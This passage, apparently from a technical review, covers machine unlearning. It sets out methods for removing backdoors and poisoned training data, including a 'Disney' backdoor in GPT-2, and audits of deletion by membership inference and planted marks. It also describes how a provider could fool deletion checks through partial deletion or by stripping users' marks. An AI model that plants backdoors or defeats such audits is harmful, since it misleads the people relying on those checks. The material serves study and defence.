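The program uses gradients and curvature to estimate how much each training picture contributed to the prediction. It then changes the stamped frog, by giving it a random label or by blurring, rotating or recolouring it, and estimates the contributions again after each change. A poisoned picture's contribution drops sharply each time because the change breaks the link between the trigger and "ship". A clean picture's contribution may drop after some changes but rarely after all of them. The program flags the training pictures whose contribution drops past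 a threshold almost every time, and the operator retrains without them.

This reduced the attack success rate below 5% in all six combinations of three attacks and two datasets, while the next best detection methods did so in three. The program also flags many clean pictures. For the patch attack on CIFAR-10, it caught 99.1% of the 500 poisoned pictures but also flagged about 2,300 clean ones, so only 17.6% of the flagged pictures were poisoned. Retraining without the flagged pictures hardly affected accuracy. Accuracy fell substantially when the operator used SCRUB or Selective Synaptic Dampening on them instead, because these methods push the model away from whatever is in the forget set.

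The share of poison found did not reliably predict whether removing it would stop the attack. The Witches' Brew attack alters pictures too slightly for people to notice and keeps their true labels. On CIFAR-10, the program found only 19.4% of its poisoned pictures, yet removing them (and the clean pictures flagged with them) lowered the attack's success rate to 0%. Removing the other 80.6% instead left the rate at 100%. With a trigger spread invisibly over the whole picture, however, the operator had to remove nearly all the poison. The 80% figure from Goel and colleagues therefore applies to their patch and to randomly found examples, and other attacks can be easier or harder to remove.

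When Li and colleagues started tracing from a known poisoned training picture instead of a misclassified test picture, the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded every time. An operator who has found 400 stamped pictures should therefore stamp the same square on a clean test picture and start tracing from the resulting mistake.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Potion works well on triggers but badly on irregular data. Schoepf, who also led the work on Potion, and colleagues tested it on 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, which had random wrong labels, labels swapped between two classes, or a trigger. They scored each method by multiplying its accuracy on the affected pictures by its accuracy on clean test pictures. Averaged over the three kinds of corruption and ten discovery rates, Potion scored 36.2, retraining 48.5 and plain gradient ascent 55.5. Pictures with random wrong labels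 don't share a small set of parameters, so using Potion on them damaged the whole model.

Schoepf and colleagues' own method, REM, scored 73.4. It first adds spare channels to the network, then uses negative preference optimisation on the found examples to weaken the bad associations in the original part. Next, it trains the enlarged network on all the data, including the missed poison. During this training, all the found examples pass through the same spare channels, which are meant to absorb the bad associations, and negative preference optimisation continues on the original part. The operator then deletes the spare channels. Replacing this redirection with ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score only to 69.8, while negative preference optimisation alone scored 56.4. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from repairing the model while continuing to suppress the found examples, although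 Schoepf and colleagues call the redirection essential.

*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove a backdoor without the original training data, provided the operator knows what the trigger looks like. The operator stamps the trigger on a small set of other pictures, labels them with the target class and briefly fine-tunes the poisoned model on them, which strengthens the backdoor. The resulting change in the parameters approximates the backdoor's direction in parameter space, so the operator subtracts a multiple of that change from the poisoned model. The operator chooses the smallest multiple that reduces attack success on the stamped pictures to 1%.

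On CLIP models with 2% to 20% of the data poisoned, this method scored 90.3 on average, where the score is accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. Models trained without poison scored 94.5, Potion scored 54.5 and fine-tuning on clean pictures scored 0. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Potion reduced the model's accuracy to chance. The comparison may be unfair to Potion, which normally uses the training set to measure overall importance but had no access to it here.

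In the most recent of these studies, Bhattacharjee and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and gave the operator 10% of the poison. Their edit changes one layer, removing the directions in its internal signals that best separate the found poison from clean pictures. For three triggers, the edit lowered attack success to between 1.5% and 7.8%, while retraining left it at 76% to 100%. The edit reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

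Editing the last layer left the trigger in the earlier layers. A single training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned pictures then restored the attack's success rate to between 76% and 100%, while the same step left a clean model at 1% to 2%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore do not recommend the edit as a defence. Searching for the missing poison and then retraining worked better on two of the three triggers, so it is the better first option for an operator able to do a full training run. The choice of method still matters when all the poison has been found, since *MUBox* (2025) reports that several unlearning methods fail even then.

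### Generalising and precise removal

A corrective method has to change the model's behaviour on pictures that the operator never supplied, namely the missed poison and any future picture with a white square. This would be a fault in a privacy deletion, where the model should lose what it learned from the withdrawn pictures but keep what it learned from similar ones that remain.

A photographer might mark 500 pictures of ships with a white square as a signature and later withdraw 50 of them. A model retrained on the rest would still associate the square with ships, because 450 signed pictures remain in the training set with their owner's consent. A precise method should leave that association largely intact, while a corrective method would erase it. An attacker could produce the same data by stamping the square on 500 real pictures of ships and keeping their true labels. No algorithm can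 determine from the pictures alone which result is right, so the operator has to decide.

Using a generalising method for the wrong task can leave a model far from the retrained one. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) deleted a random 10% of the CIFAR-100 training pictures in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*. After Selective Synaptic Dampening, accuracy on the forgotten pictures differed from the retrained model's by 74 percentage points, compared with about 19 for gradient ascent. Foster and colleagues had reported competitive results on privacy deletions, so the settings may partly explain the gap. But there are also few parameters specific to a random forget set for the method to shrink, and a threshold low enough to have any effect will select parameters that every picture uses.

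RELOAD, Newatia and colleagues' own method, takes one ascent step, resets the parameters it links most closely to the forget set and fine-tunes on the retain set. It came within 0.3 points of the retrained model on the same deletion, and it also repaired a CIFAR-10 model when the operator had found only 10 of 100 poisoned pictures. One method can therefore do well on both kinds of test, but the conflict remains, because a random forget set has no common pattern that a method could wrongly extend to the retained pictures. When the forget set was 100 pictures from a single class, RELOAD's gap from the retrained model grew to 3.4 points.

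An unlearning method that generalises too far is most likely to harm people whose records resemble the deleted ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that if people choose which records to delete, the deletions may change the model's predictions for others who share their attributes. The earlier gradient ascent experiment similarly damaged the model's predictions for couches, with little effect on overall accuracy. An operator who uses a corrective method on private records should therefore check accuracy on the most similar retained records. After a backdoor repair, the operator should instead check that the model's behaviour has changed on stamped pictures that were not in the forget set.

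## Testing removal with membership inference attacks

After unlearning a private record, an operator needs to check whether an attacker can still detect that the model was trained on it. The usual test is a membership inference attack on the unlearned model, but an ordinary attack is not quite suited to this task because it distinguishes training records from unseen ones. An unlearned record fits neither category, since the model was trained on it and then changed to undo that training.

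Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapted the membership game to unlearning. The challenger trains a model, unlearns a forget set and flips a coin. The attacker receives the unlearned model and a picture, which comes from the forget set if the coin lands heads and from outside the training data if it lands tails. A model retrained without the forget set was trained on neither kind of picture, so if unlearning matches retraining, no attacker can guess the coin flip better than chance when the forget set is random.

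The difference matters most when unlearning goes too far, as in the earlier frog example, where the loss should be 0.15 but rises to 3.0. An attacker who looks for low losses calls the frog a non-member, so the operator reports a success. An attacker who has studied unlearned models would recognise the frog as a forgotten example. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the operator's mistake illusory forgetting in *SMI*. They trace it to audits that train an attack on members and non-members and then apply it to forgotten examples, which may resemble neither.

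### The likelihood-ratio audit step by step

The strongest common audit builds on LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, which uses a separate rule for each example. Hayes and colleagues call their version for unlearning U-LiRA. To test the frog, the auditor does the following:

1. Draw many training sets that include the frog, and train a shadow model on each.
2. Unlearn the frog from every shadow model with the method under test.
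3. Train a second group of models on the same sets without the frog.
4. Record a score for the frog in every model, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class.
5. Fit one normal distribution (a bell curve) to the scores from the unlearned models and another to the scores from the retrained ones.
6. Compute the frog's score in the model under audit, and divide the height of the "unlearned" curve at that score by the height of the "retrained" curve.

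A ratio above 1 suggests that the model trained on the frog and then unlearned it. The auditor uses this score instead of the probability because it spreads out values close to 100%. A probability of 99% gives a score of 4.6, and 99.9% gives 6.9.

For example, suppose the frog's scores average 4 in the unlearned models and 2 in the retrained ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The model under audit gives "frog" a probability of 97%, which is a score of 3.48. At that score, the "unlearned" curve has a height of 0.348 and the "retrained" curve 0.134, a ratio of 2.6. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the model was once trained on the frog is 72%.

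If the auditor guesses that a model has unlearned the frog whenever its score is above 3, halfway between the two averages, the guess is right 84% of the time. But 16% of the models that never trained on the frog also score above 3. To keep false positives at 1%, the auditor has to raise the cut-off to 4.33, which identifies 37% of the models that unlearned the frog. This true positive rate at a low false positive rate shows how often an attacker could be confident that a model had unlearned the frog.

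A second picture shows a half-hidden cat, and its scores average 0 in the unlearned models and −2 in the retrained ones. A score of 1 is strong evidence that the model once trained on the cat, but the same score suggests that it never trained on the frog. The auditor is right 84% of the time on both pictures with a separate rule for each, but only 67% of the time with the best single cut-off.

### How an average near 50% hides exposed records

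Suppose an audit covers 500 forgotten and 500 unseen pictures, and the attacker can identify five of the forgotten pictures with certainty but has to guess on the other 995. The expected accuracy is (5 + 497.5)/1,000, or about 50.3%, which looks like a success for the operator even though the five people in the identified pictures have no protection. With a cut-off strict enough to flag only one unseen picture, the attacker flags about six forgotten ones. The true positive rate is then 1.2% at a false positive rate of 0.2%, six times what guessing would give.

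For this reason, the auditor should report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate and also check the results for individual pictures. A small test limits how low a false positive rate the auditor can measure reliably. With 200 unseen pictures, a 1% rate is two false alarms, so one more or one fewer can change the result noticeably.

### The results that changed the field's view

Most tests before 2024 applied the same rule to every picture. Hayes and colleagues compared the best of these attacks with U-LiRA. They trained 256 ResNet-18 networks on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. From each network, they separately unlearned 40 forget sets of 200 pictures, all from a single class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. Half of these served as shadow models and half as targets. For each picture in the class, they fitted the two curves to 128 models that had forgotten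 it and 128 that had never trained on it.

The rival attack came from the paper by Kurmanji and colleagues that introduced SCRUB. It trains a simple classifier on the tested model's outputs for some pictures labelled as forgotten or unseen, then measures the classifier's accuracy on the rest. Learning from the tested model should give this attack an advantage over U-LiRA, which learns only from other models.

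Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 85% of the time. After unlearning with SCRUB or with sparse fine-tuning (training on the retain set while pushing many parameters towards zero), the common attack's accuracy fell below 60%, but U-LiRA's stayed above 70%. U-LiRA's improvement over guessing was two to three times as large as the common attack's. Every method also left some forgotten pictures easier to identify than before unlearning.

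Hayes and colleagues then tested PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers along with 300 handmade examples: 100 random strings, 100 containing invented private facts and 100 giving false or hostile answers. They unlearned one group at a time, either by gradient ascent on that group or by further training on the rest. Neither method worked. With further training, U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80% for the private facts or the false answers. The random strings were hardest to identify after two passes, but by the tenth they were as easy to identify as at the start.

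One explanation is that examples need different amounts of unlearning, as the section on gradient ascent showed. Hayes and colleagues tried to account for this by dropping a random string from the forget set once its probability had fallen to its level in models that never trained on it. The probabilities of many dropped strings kept falling anyway, probably because the model was learning to give every random string a high loss. U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 75%.

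Chance also affects the result for any one person. For one CIFAR-10 picture, Hayes and colleagues made 100 unlearned models that differed only in the order of the training batches. U-LiRA correctly identified the picture as forgotten in 90 of them and missed it in the other ten. An operator who audited one of those ten would have concluded that the picture was safe, although the same procedure usually exposed it.

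The networks behind these figures reached only 73% accuracy on new pictures because each was trained on half the data, without shifted or mirrored copies. Such networks overfit heavily, which makes membership easier to detect. The experiment shows convincingly that weak attacks make networks seem more private than they are, but the 70% figure may not hold for a better classifier.

### Separating privacy from closeness to retraining

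U-LiRA fits its "never trained" curve to retrained models, but a real attacker sees only the unlearned model. Unlearning can change that model's output even for pictures it never trained on. Suppose an unseen picture of a frog scores 2 in a retrained model, but unlearning lowers the scores of all frogs, so that the unseen frog and a forgotten one both score 1. The attacker cannot tell the two pictures apart, so the forgotten one is private, even though the unlearned model is far from the retrained one.

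In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) therefore measure the two properties separately with an audit called RULI. For privacy, they compare a picture's scores in models that unlearned it with its scores in models that never trained on it but unlearned other pictures. For efficacy (how closely unlearning matches retraining), they compare its scores in models that unlearned it with its scores in models trained without it. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that U-LiRA can perform badly if unlearning distorts the scores. RULI addresses this weakness by fitting smooth curves of any shape instead of bell curves.

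RULI also chooses the pictures deliberately. Naderloui and colleagues used LiRA to find 600 CIFAR-10 pictures that the network had memorised strongly and 600 that it had hardly memorised. They put both kinds in the forget set but attacked only the strongly memorised ones. The table compares this choice of pictures with the usual random one. GA+ is gradient ascent followed by training on the retain set. "Found" is the share of forgotten pictures that the attacker identified at a false positive rate of 1%.

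| Method | Random pictures: attack accuracy | Random pictures: found | Memorised pictures: attack accuracy | Memorised pictures: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse fine-tuning | 48.0% | 1.0% | 53.4% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 51.8% | 3.0% | 68.3% | 8.5% |
| GA+ | 54.8% | 7.0% | 68.5% | 22.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 52.8% | 4.0% | 72.4% | 18.5% |

All four methods look nearly perfect by average accuracy on random pictures. On memorised pictures, GA+ and SCRUB have the same attack accuracy, but the attacker can confidently identify almost three times as many pictures after GA+ as after SCRUB. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that the mixture is hard to unlearn because each step averages the gradients of both kinds of picture, which leaves too small a change for the memorised ones.

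Over ten runs, the choice of images affected the results more than the choice of attack. When Naderloui and colleagues ran their own version of U-LiRA against SCRUB on random images from one class, it was right only 53.8% of the time and found 1.1% of the forgotten images. Using memorised images instead raised the share found to 8.6%, while using RULI on the random images raised it only to 1.7%. Using RULI on memorised images raised it to 11.8%.

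The 53.8% is much lower than the 70% or more that Hayes and colleagues measured for the same method. The networks in the later study reached at least 88% accuracy, and Naderloui and colleagues tuned SCRUB separately for each kind of forget set. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

The privacy and efficacy tests can disagree. In the ten runs with memorised pictures, sparse fine-tuning had the better privacy result, with an attack accuracy of 54.4% compared with 65.5% for SCRUB. But the efficacy attack distinguished its results from those of retraining 81.1% of the time, compared with 67.4% for SCRUB. Sparse fine-tuning therefore hid the forgotten pictures well but produced a model unlike the retrained one. An operator who only has to prevent identification might accept sparse fine-tuning, but one who has promised equivalence to retraining should not.

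### Turning attack success into a test of a certificate

An attack can also refute a claimed guarantee. When δ is zero, the limit on an attacker's true positive rate given earlier for differential privacy also applies to a certificate that compares the unlearned model with ordinary retraining. Rearranging it gives

ε ≥ log(true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

In the frog example, a true positive rate of 37% at a false positive rate of 1% means ε is at least 3.6, so a provider who claimed ε = 1 would be wrong. A real audit must also account for random error in the measured rates.

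Sarmasarkar and colleagues developed such an audit for whole forget sets. They divide the candidate data into batches, train on a random half of the batches and then unlearn that half. The auditor guesses which batches the model was trained on and may abstain when unsure. After several runs, a statistical test gives the smallest ε consistent with the number of correct guesses, at 95% confidence. The table shows these lower bounds for a small image network and for a model trained on Shakespeare's characters. The image results use random deletion.

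| Method | CIFAR-100 pictures | Shakespeare text |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning, certified | About 0 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Newton-style step, certified only for convex losses | 142.5 | 4.2 |

An ε of 80 allows one probability to be more than 10³⁴ times another, so it gives no meaningful guarantee. Individual pictures may still be hard to identify, because each run forgot 2,250 pictures and small advantages add up over that many guesses. Divided evenly, an ε of 80 comes to less than 0.04 per picture. The result rules out a useful certificate for the whole forget set, but finding the people at risk still requires a per-example audit.

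The near-zero results for noisy fine-tuning need just as much care. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested claimed values of ε up to 100,000 and found almost no leakage at any of them. Their audit used only six large batches, and the model trained on three of them, so there were 20 possible answers. By their formula, even a perfect score in all 100 runs would have shown only that ε was at least about 3.2, so the audit could not have contradicted any claimed value above that.

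In two tests on simple convex problems with a claimed ε of 5, the attacks gave lower bounds on ε of at most 0.3 in one and 1.5 in the other. The true ε may be smaller than claimed, or the attack may be too weak to reveal it. A low bound also doesn't guarantee removal for a method that has no proof, such as gradient ascent, which had a bound of 0.17 on Shakespeare.

### Leakage from retained records

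Unlearning can expose people who never asked for a deletion. Hayes and colleagues found that, in the class they studied, U-LiRA's confidence about membership rose for over half of the retained pictures after SCRUB and after sparse fine-tuning, and for nearly 70% after NegGrad+. They point out that many unlearning methods train further on the retain set, which makes overfitting to it more likely.

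Full retraining can have the same effect. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of retained pictures that an ordinary attack correctly identified as members, before and after unlearning. On CIFAR-10, the share rose from about 80% to over 90% with retraining, from 81% to 88% with SCRUB and from 79% to 88% with gradient ascent. It also rose for sharded and sparse training. Because the measure counts only retained pictures, part of the rise could come from the attack labelling more pictures as members overall. But the model's outputs for retained and unseen pictures also moved further apart, so the increase in exposure seems real.

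An unlearning method that matches retraining can still make retained records easier to identify, so an audit should compare those records' exposure in the unlearned model with their exposure in both the original and the retrained model. The first comparison shows whether exposure increased after the deletion, and the second shows whether the unlearning method caused the increase. An attacker who can query both the old and the new model learns even more about retained records, according to *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025).

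Unlearning can also reduce a model's accuracy on retained images that it had memorised. On CIFAR-10, Naderloui and colleagues found that a retrained model classified 96% of these images correctly, compared with 70% for a model unlearned with SCRUB and 45% for one unlearned with sparse fine-tuning, even though accuracy on the whole retain set stayed above 94%.

### Why output scores cannot prove removal

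Every audit so far relies on the model's outputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no score based on outputs can show that a network has lost the information. They start with any model that passes the test, such as a retrained one, and add all the original model's hidden features to one of its layers, connected to the output with weights of zero. The modified model gives the same output as before for every input, so it gets the same result on every accuracy test and membership attack that queries it. Yet anyone who can read the hidden layer can recover whatever the original features revealed.

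A simple way to delete a class has a similar effect. If the operator removes the output for "ship" from a classifier, its accuracy on ships drops to zero, but every hidden layer stays the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried 14 methods for making a small network forget the digit 3. Almost all of them, including removing the output, reduced accuracy on that digit to 0.6% or less. The researchers then used probes to read the hidden layers of each network and of five networks retrained without the digit. None of the approximate methods matched the retrained networks on every probe. Some left the digit too easy to recover, and others erased more than retraining would have.

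How much this matters depends on who has access. If outsiders can only query the model, features with zero weight cannot affect the outputs they see, and a strong output test measures the actual risk. If the operator publishes the parameters or trains the model further, the hidden information can resurface, just as the backdoor in the previous section returned after one training step. The proof also shows only that such a model can exist, not that ordinary unlearning usually produces one.

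*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a dishonest provider can pass two common kinds of verification while keeping what the model learned from the deleted data. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) found the same for tests based on accuracy, LiRA and changes in the model's probabilities. On average, these tests accepted about 97% of submissions whose internal representations had not changed.

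### Checking inside the model

Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the internal signals of the old and new models instead. Their check measures four changes for each forgotten picture: which units respond, how far the signals move, whether the picture has different nearest neighbours, and whether it still lies close to other pictures of its class. It also measures these changes for retained pictures, to allow for general drift. The provider passes if at least two of the measures change clearly more for the forgotten pictures than they would under a random split of the pictures.

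The tests covered retraining, SISA and four approximate methods, including SCRUB and Selective Synaptic Dampening, on two datasets of object images and one of faces. On average, the check correctly accepted 98.9% of whole-class deletions and 94.9% of deletions of random images. It also rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions.

These figures measure whether the provider ran an unlearning method, which doesn't prove that the data's influence was removed. The check accepted SCRUB's random deletions about 95% of the time, although the audits described above found that SCRUB leaves detectable traces. When Zhou and colleagues removed only 75% of the requested pictures before retraining, the check still passed 84% of the class requests and 65% of the random ones. It can therefore catch a provider who did nothing, but it can't show that the result matches retraining. It also assumes that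 the provider can't falsify the internal signals.

### Reading a failed attack

If an attack succeeds on the unlearned model but does no better than chance on a retrained one, that is strong evidence that unlearning fell short. A failed attack shows only that one attacker, with a particular kind of access, could not identify the forgotten pictures in a particular test. If the auditor tests 200 forgotten pictures and identifies none, up to about 1.5% of such pictures could still be identifiable, at 95% confidence. That estimate applies only to pictures like those tested.

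An attack's failure on an unlearned model is more informative if the same attack succeeds on the original model and fails after an exact deletion. On 256 small linear models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that U-LiRA did no better than chance after exact deletion if the attacker saw only the new model. The operator should also check test accuracy, in case the attack failed only because unlearning ruined the model.

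Many evaluations still use weak attacks. For instance, *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses one shadow model and a single classifier for all images in its membership audit, though it also compares outputs with a retrained model. Hayes and colleagues found that unlearning methods ranked similarly under the common attack and U-LiRA, so an attack that needs little compute might suffice for a first comparison. However, *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the choice of attack can change the ranking, so even this use is risky.

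Sun and colleagues propose an audit that needs less computation and no shadow models. It treats the model's internal signals for the forgotten pictures as a mixture of those for members and non-members, and estimates the non-members' share. In a simplified version with one signal, if the average is 10 for members, 4 for non-members and 5.5 for forgotten pictures, the share is (10 − 5.5)/(10 − 4), or 75%. But if ascent has pushed the forgotten pictures' average below that of non-members, to 2, no mixture fits. The estimate would then be capped at 100%, which looks like complete forgetting. An estimate for the whole group can also miss a few people who are still exposed.

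### Access and computing

The table gives the requirements of each audit, with the computing used in the experiments above.

| Audit | Access the auditor needs | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier for all pictures | The model's outputs, with known forgotten and unseen pictures | One small classifier and few or no shadow models |
| U-LiRA | Training data, training procedure and unlearning method | 256 trained and 10,240 unlearned models |
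| RULI | The same as U-LiRA | 90 shadow models |
| Lower bound on ε (Sarmasarkar and colleagues) | The same, plus the initial parameters and the order of the data | 60 runs for each uncertified method, about 1,100 for noisy fine-tuning |
| Comparison of layers (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | Internal signals and the retain set | Five retrained models |
| Check of internal changes (Zhou and colleagues) | Internal signals of the old and new models | 4.4 seconds for one CIFAR-10 request |

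A per-example audit takes less computation when it reuses models well. Naderloui and colleagues estimate that with RULI, collecting 30 unlearned shadow models for each of 1,200 pictures takes 36 times as much computation as training one shadow model. With U-LiRA, they estimate that it takes about 270 times as much.

A full audit is worthwhile for an unlearning method that the operator plans to use on many requests. It makes no sense for a single deletion, because an operator who can train dozens of shadow models can retrain the real one instead. The audit should test the kinds of records that people are likely to withdraw, including the most strongly memorised ones. If a model is too large to train more than once, the operator can audit smaller models or, as with PaLM 2, only the fine-tuning stage, though auditing fine-tuning alone gives little evidence about data from the original training.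 People who have asked for a deletion usually have only the model's outputs, so they cannot run the stronger audits themselves.

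## Testing removal with planted data

Shadow-model audits need many models to estimate how a given picture would score on a model that had never trained on it. An auditor who controls some of the training data can avoid this by planting examples whose effect on the model is easy to recognise. The planted examples have to be in the training set before training starts, so the approach suits people who expect to ask for deletion later and operators who want to evaluate an unlearning method before relying on it.

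### A private mark

As the first section described, users can check a deletion with a private backdoor, which does little harm if only its owner knows the trigger. *Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a statistical test. The user adds a mark to some of their pictures, such as four randomly placed pixels set to a fixed value, and gives the marked pictures a randomly chosen target label. After requesting deletion, the user sends the service new pictures with the mark and counts the answers that match the target label, called hits.

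If the provider has deleted the data, the model has never seen the mark. With ten classes and a random target, about one marked picture in ten should then be a hit by chance. If the data remain, the hit rate should be much higher. Write q for the hit rate after a real deletion and p for the rate if the data remain. The probability of exactly k hits in n queries is

(n choose k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k)

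where r is q or p. The user sets a number of hits at which to conclude that the data remain, and this rule can go wrong in two ways. It can accuse an honest provider, or it can miss a dishonest one. The table gives both error rates for five queries with q = 10% and p = 80%.

| Hits needed for an accusation | Honest provider accused | Dishonest provider missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
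| 4 | 0.05% | 26.3% |

With a fixed number of queries, lowering one error rate raises the other. More queries can lower both.

For CIFAR-10, Sommer and colleagues divided the pictures among 500 simulated users, and 5% of the users marked half of their pictures. The hit rate was 95.7% for users whose data were in the training set and 7.8% for users whose data were not. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 91.0% to 90.5%. With 30 queries and a limit of 0.1% on false accusations, the user accuses the provider after nine or more hits. A provider that had kept the data would go undetected with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. A simple membership attack with the same number of queries and limit would miss such a provider 95% of the time.

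At these hit rates, the user needs fewer than 30 queries. With eight queries and a threshold of five hits, both error rates are already below 0.1%. More queries help when the mark is weaker.

The tiny error rate also depends on the assumption that every user's mark works as well as the average one. When Sommer and colleagues allowed for differences between users, a single CIFAR-10 user with 30 queries missed a dishonest provider 3.8% of the time, while two users who pooled their results missed one 0.1% of the time. Some users whose data were never in the training set also saw high hit rates, probably because another user had chosen a similar mark and the same target, and they could wrongly accuse an honest provider. Users can reduce this risk by choosing several marks with different targets and judging by the lowest hit rate.

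Users can estimate p by querying the model with the first mark before they request deletion, and q by querying it with a second mark that they never put into any training picture. If the first mark doesn't work before the request, its failure afterwards is no evidence of deletion.

### How a provider could pass without deleting

A provider that wants to keep the data might try to remove users' marks with a backdoor defence. Sommer and colleagues tested three defences on CIFAR-10, again with 30 queries and a 0.1% limit on false accusations.

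| Provider's defence | Hit rate if the data remain | Hit rate after deletion | Dishonest provider missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 7.8% | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Neural Cleanse (trigger reconstruction) | 75.9% | 11.0% | 0.00001% |
| NAD (fine-tuning with a teacher model) | 74.9% | 9.6% | 0.00003% |
| SPECTRE (filtering out suspect examples) | 59.4% | 7.3% | 0.03% |

Neural Cleanse works poorly when most classes are targets. Most classes probably were targets here, because about 20 users had each planted a mark with a random target.

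Partial deletion is a bigger problem for the test. When Sommer and colleagues removed half of the marked pictures before training, the hit rate was still 80.6%. It fell to 25.2% when they removed 70% and to 10.1%, about the level of chance, when they removed 90%. A provider could therefore keep a tenth of the marked pictures and almost always pass. It could also disable the trigger and keep the rest of what it learned from the pictures. A provider that can tell who is asking could answer that user from a separate model, so Sommer and colleagues assume that queries are anonymous.

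The test is therefore best at catching a provider that ignored a request altogether. It is also practical for outsiders, since it needs only predicted labels and a few dozen examples. An operator needs a more sensitive test to detect any faint trace left by an approximate method.

### A signal hidden in random noise

Pawelczyk and colleagues designed a test that uses random noise as the mark. It works as follows:

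1. Choose some training pictures at random. Add a separate random number, drawn from a bell curve, to every colour value in each picture. Keep the true label and store the noise.
2. Train the model on the training set with these noisy pictures in place of the originals.
3. Unlearn all the noisy pictures.
4. Give the unlearned model the original, clean version of each picture and compute the input gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each colour value increased.
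5. Multiply each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the stored noise, add up the products and normalise the total.

The score for each picture is

sum of (gradient × noise) ÷ (noise level × length of the gradient)

where the noise level is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose a picture has only two colour values, with a gradient of (3, 4), noise of (0.6, −0.2) and a noise level of 0.5. The products add up to 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0, and the gradient has length 5, so the score is 1.0 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4.

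If the noise has no influence on the model, positive and negative products tend to cancel. The scores then follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever the model. If it still has an influence, the mean moves away from zero.

Pawelczyk and colleagues describe this shift as positive, but in the example they plot it is negative. A negative shift makes sense because training lowers the loss on the noisy picture, so the loss should tend to fall from the clean picture to the noisy one. The important quantity is the shift's distance from zero. The example uses a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on 750 noisy pictures. The mean shift was −0.346 before unlearning and −0.234 after fine-tuning with added noise, compared with 0.013 for noise not used in training.

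The average of 750 independent scores has a standard error of 1/√750, or 0.037. A mean of −0.234 is therefore more than six standard errors from zero, which is very strong evidence that a trace remains in the group. However, a shift of this size lets an auditor identify only about 1.8% of the individual noisy pictures at a false positive rate of 1%.

One training run is enough to show that a removal failed, because the auditor sampled the noise and so knows in advance how the scores behave when the noise has no influence. A likelihood-ratio audit needs shadow models to learn this. All 750 measurements also come from the same model. The scoring takes little compute, but it requires access to gradients, which users of a service normally don't have.

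### Eight methods against four kinds of poison

Pawelczyk and colleagues used this test, along with three attacks, to evaluate eight unlearning methods. Five appeared in earlier sections: gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB, Selective Synaptic Dampening and noisy fine-tuning, which was used here without a certificate. The sixth was ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set. The other two change only the last three layers, one by training them further and the other by retraining them from scratch.

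Every method received all the poisoned examples as its forget set and could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training. The models were a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes and GPT-2, an older language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on film reviews for ten passes. There were four kinds of poison:

- **Indiscriminate poison** lowers accuracy on all pictures. The attacker picks a bad set of parameters and designs examples whose gradients cancel those of the clean data there, so that training can settle at that point.
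- **Targeted poison** makes the image classifier mislabel one chosen test picture. This was the Witches' Brew attack described earlier.
- **A backdoor** makes the language model give the attacker's answer for reviews that contain the word "Disney".
- **Gaussian noise** is the harmless signal described above. For text, the researchers added it to the lists of numbers that represent the words.

No method removed every kind of poison. The damage from indiscriminate poison was the easiest to repair. With 750 poisoned pictures, the classifier's test accuracy was 81.7% before unlearning. The table shows its accuracy after unlearning for three budgets, where one pass is about 1% of the original training.

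| Method | 2 passes | 6 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining benchmark | 87.0% | 88.8% | 89.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 83.7% | 86.8% | 87.7% |
| SCRUB | 83.7% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| Further training of the last layers | 68.1% | 70.3% | 71.2% |
| Retraining of the last layers | 29.3% | 43.5% | 49.9% |
| NegGrad+ and gradient ascent | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With 1,250 poisoned pictures, ten passes of ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, recovering most of the loss. SCRUB partly repaired the model in the same test, raising accuracy to 84.2% by Pawelczyk and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it failed completely against this attack. Both methods that changed only the last layers made the model worse than the poisoned one, and the two ascent methods reduced its accuracy to chance.

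The results differed for Gaussian noise. The next table shows the share of 750 noisy pictures that the auditor could identify after unlearning with the full budget, at a false positive rate of 1%. Perfect removal would give 1%.

| Method | Noisy pictures identified | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 2.8% | – |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 2.8% | 90.2% |
| Further training of the last layers | 2.7% | 90.2% |
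| Retraining of the last layers | 2.6% | 88.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4% | 85.0% |
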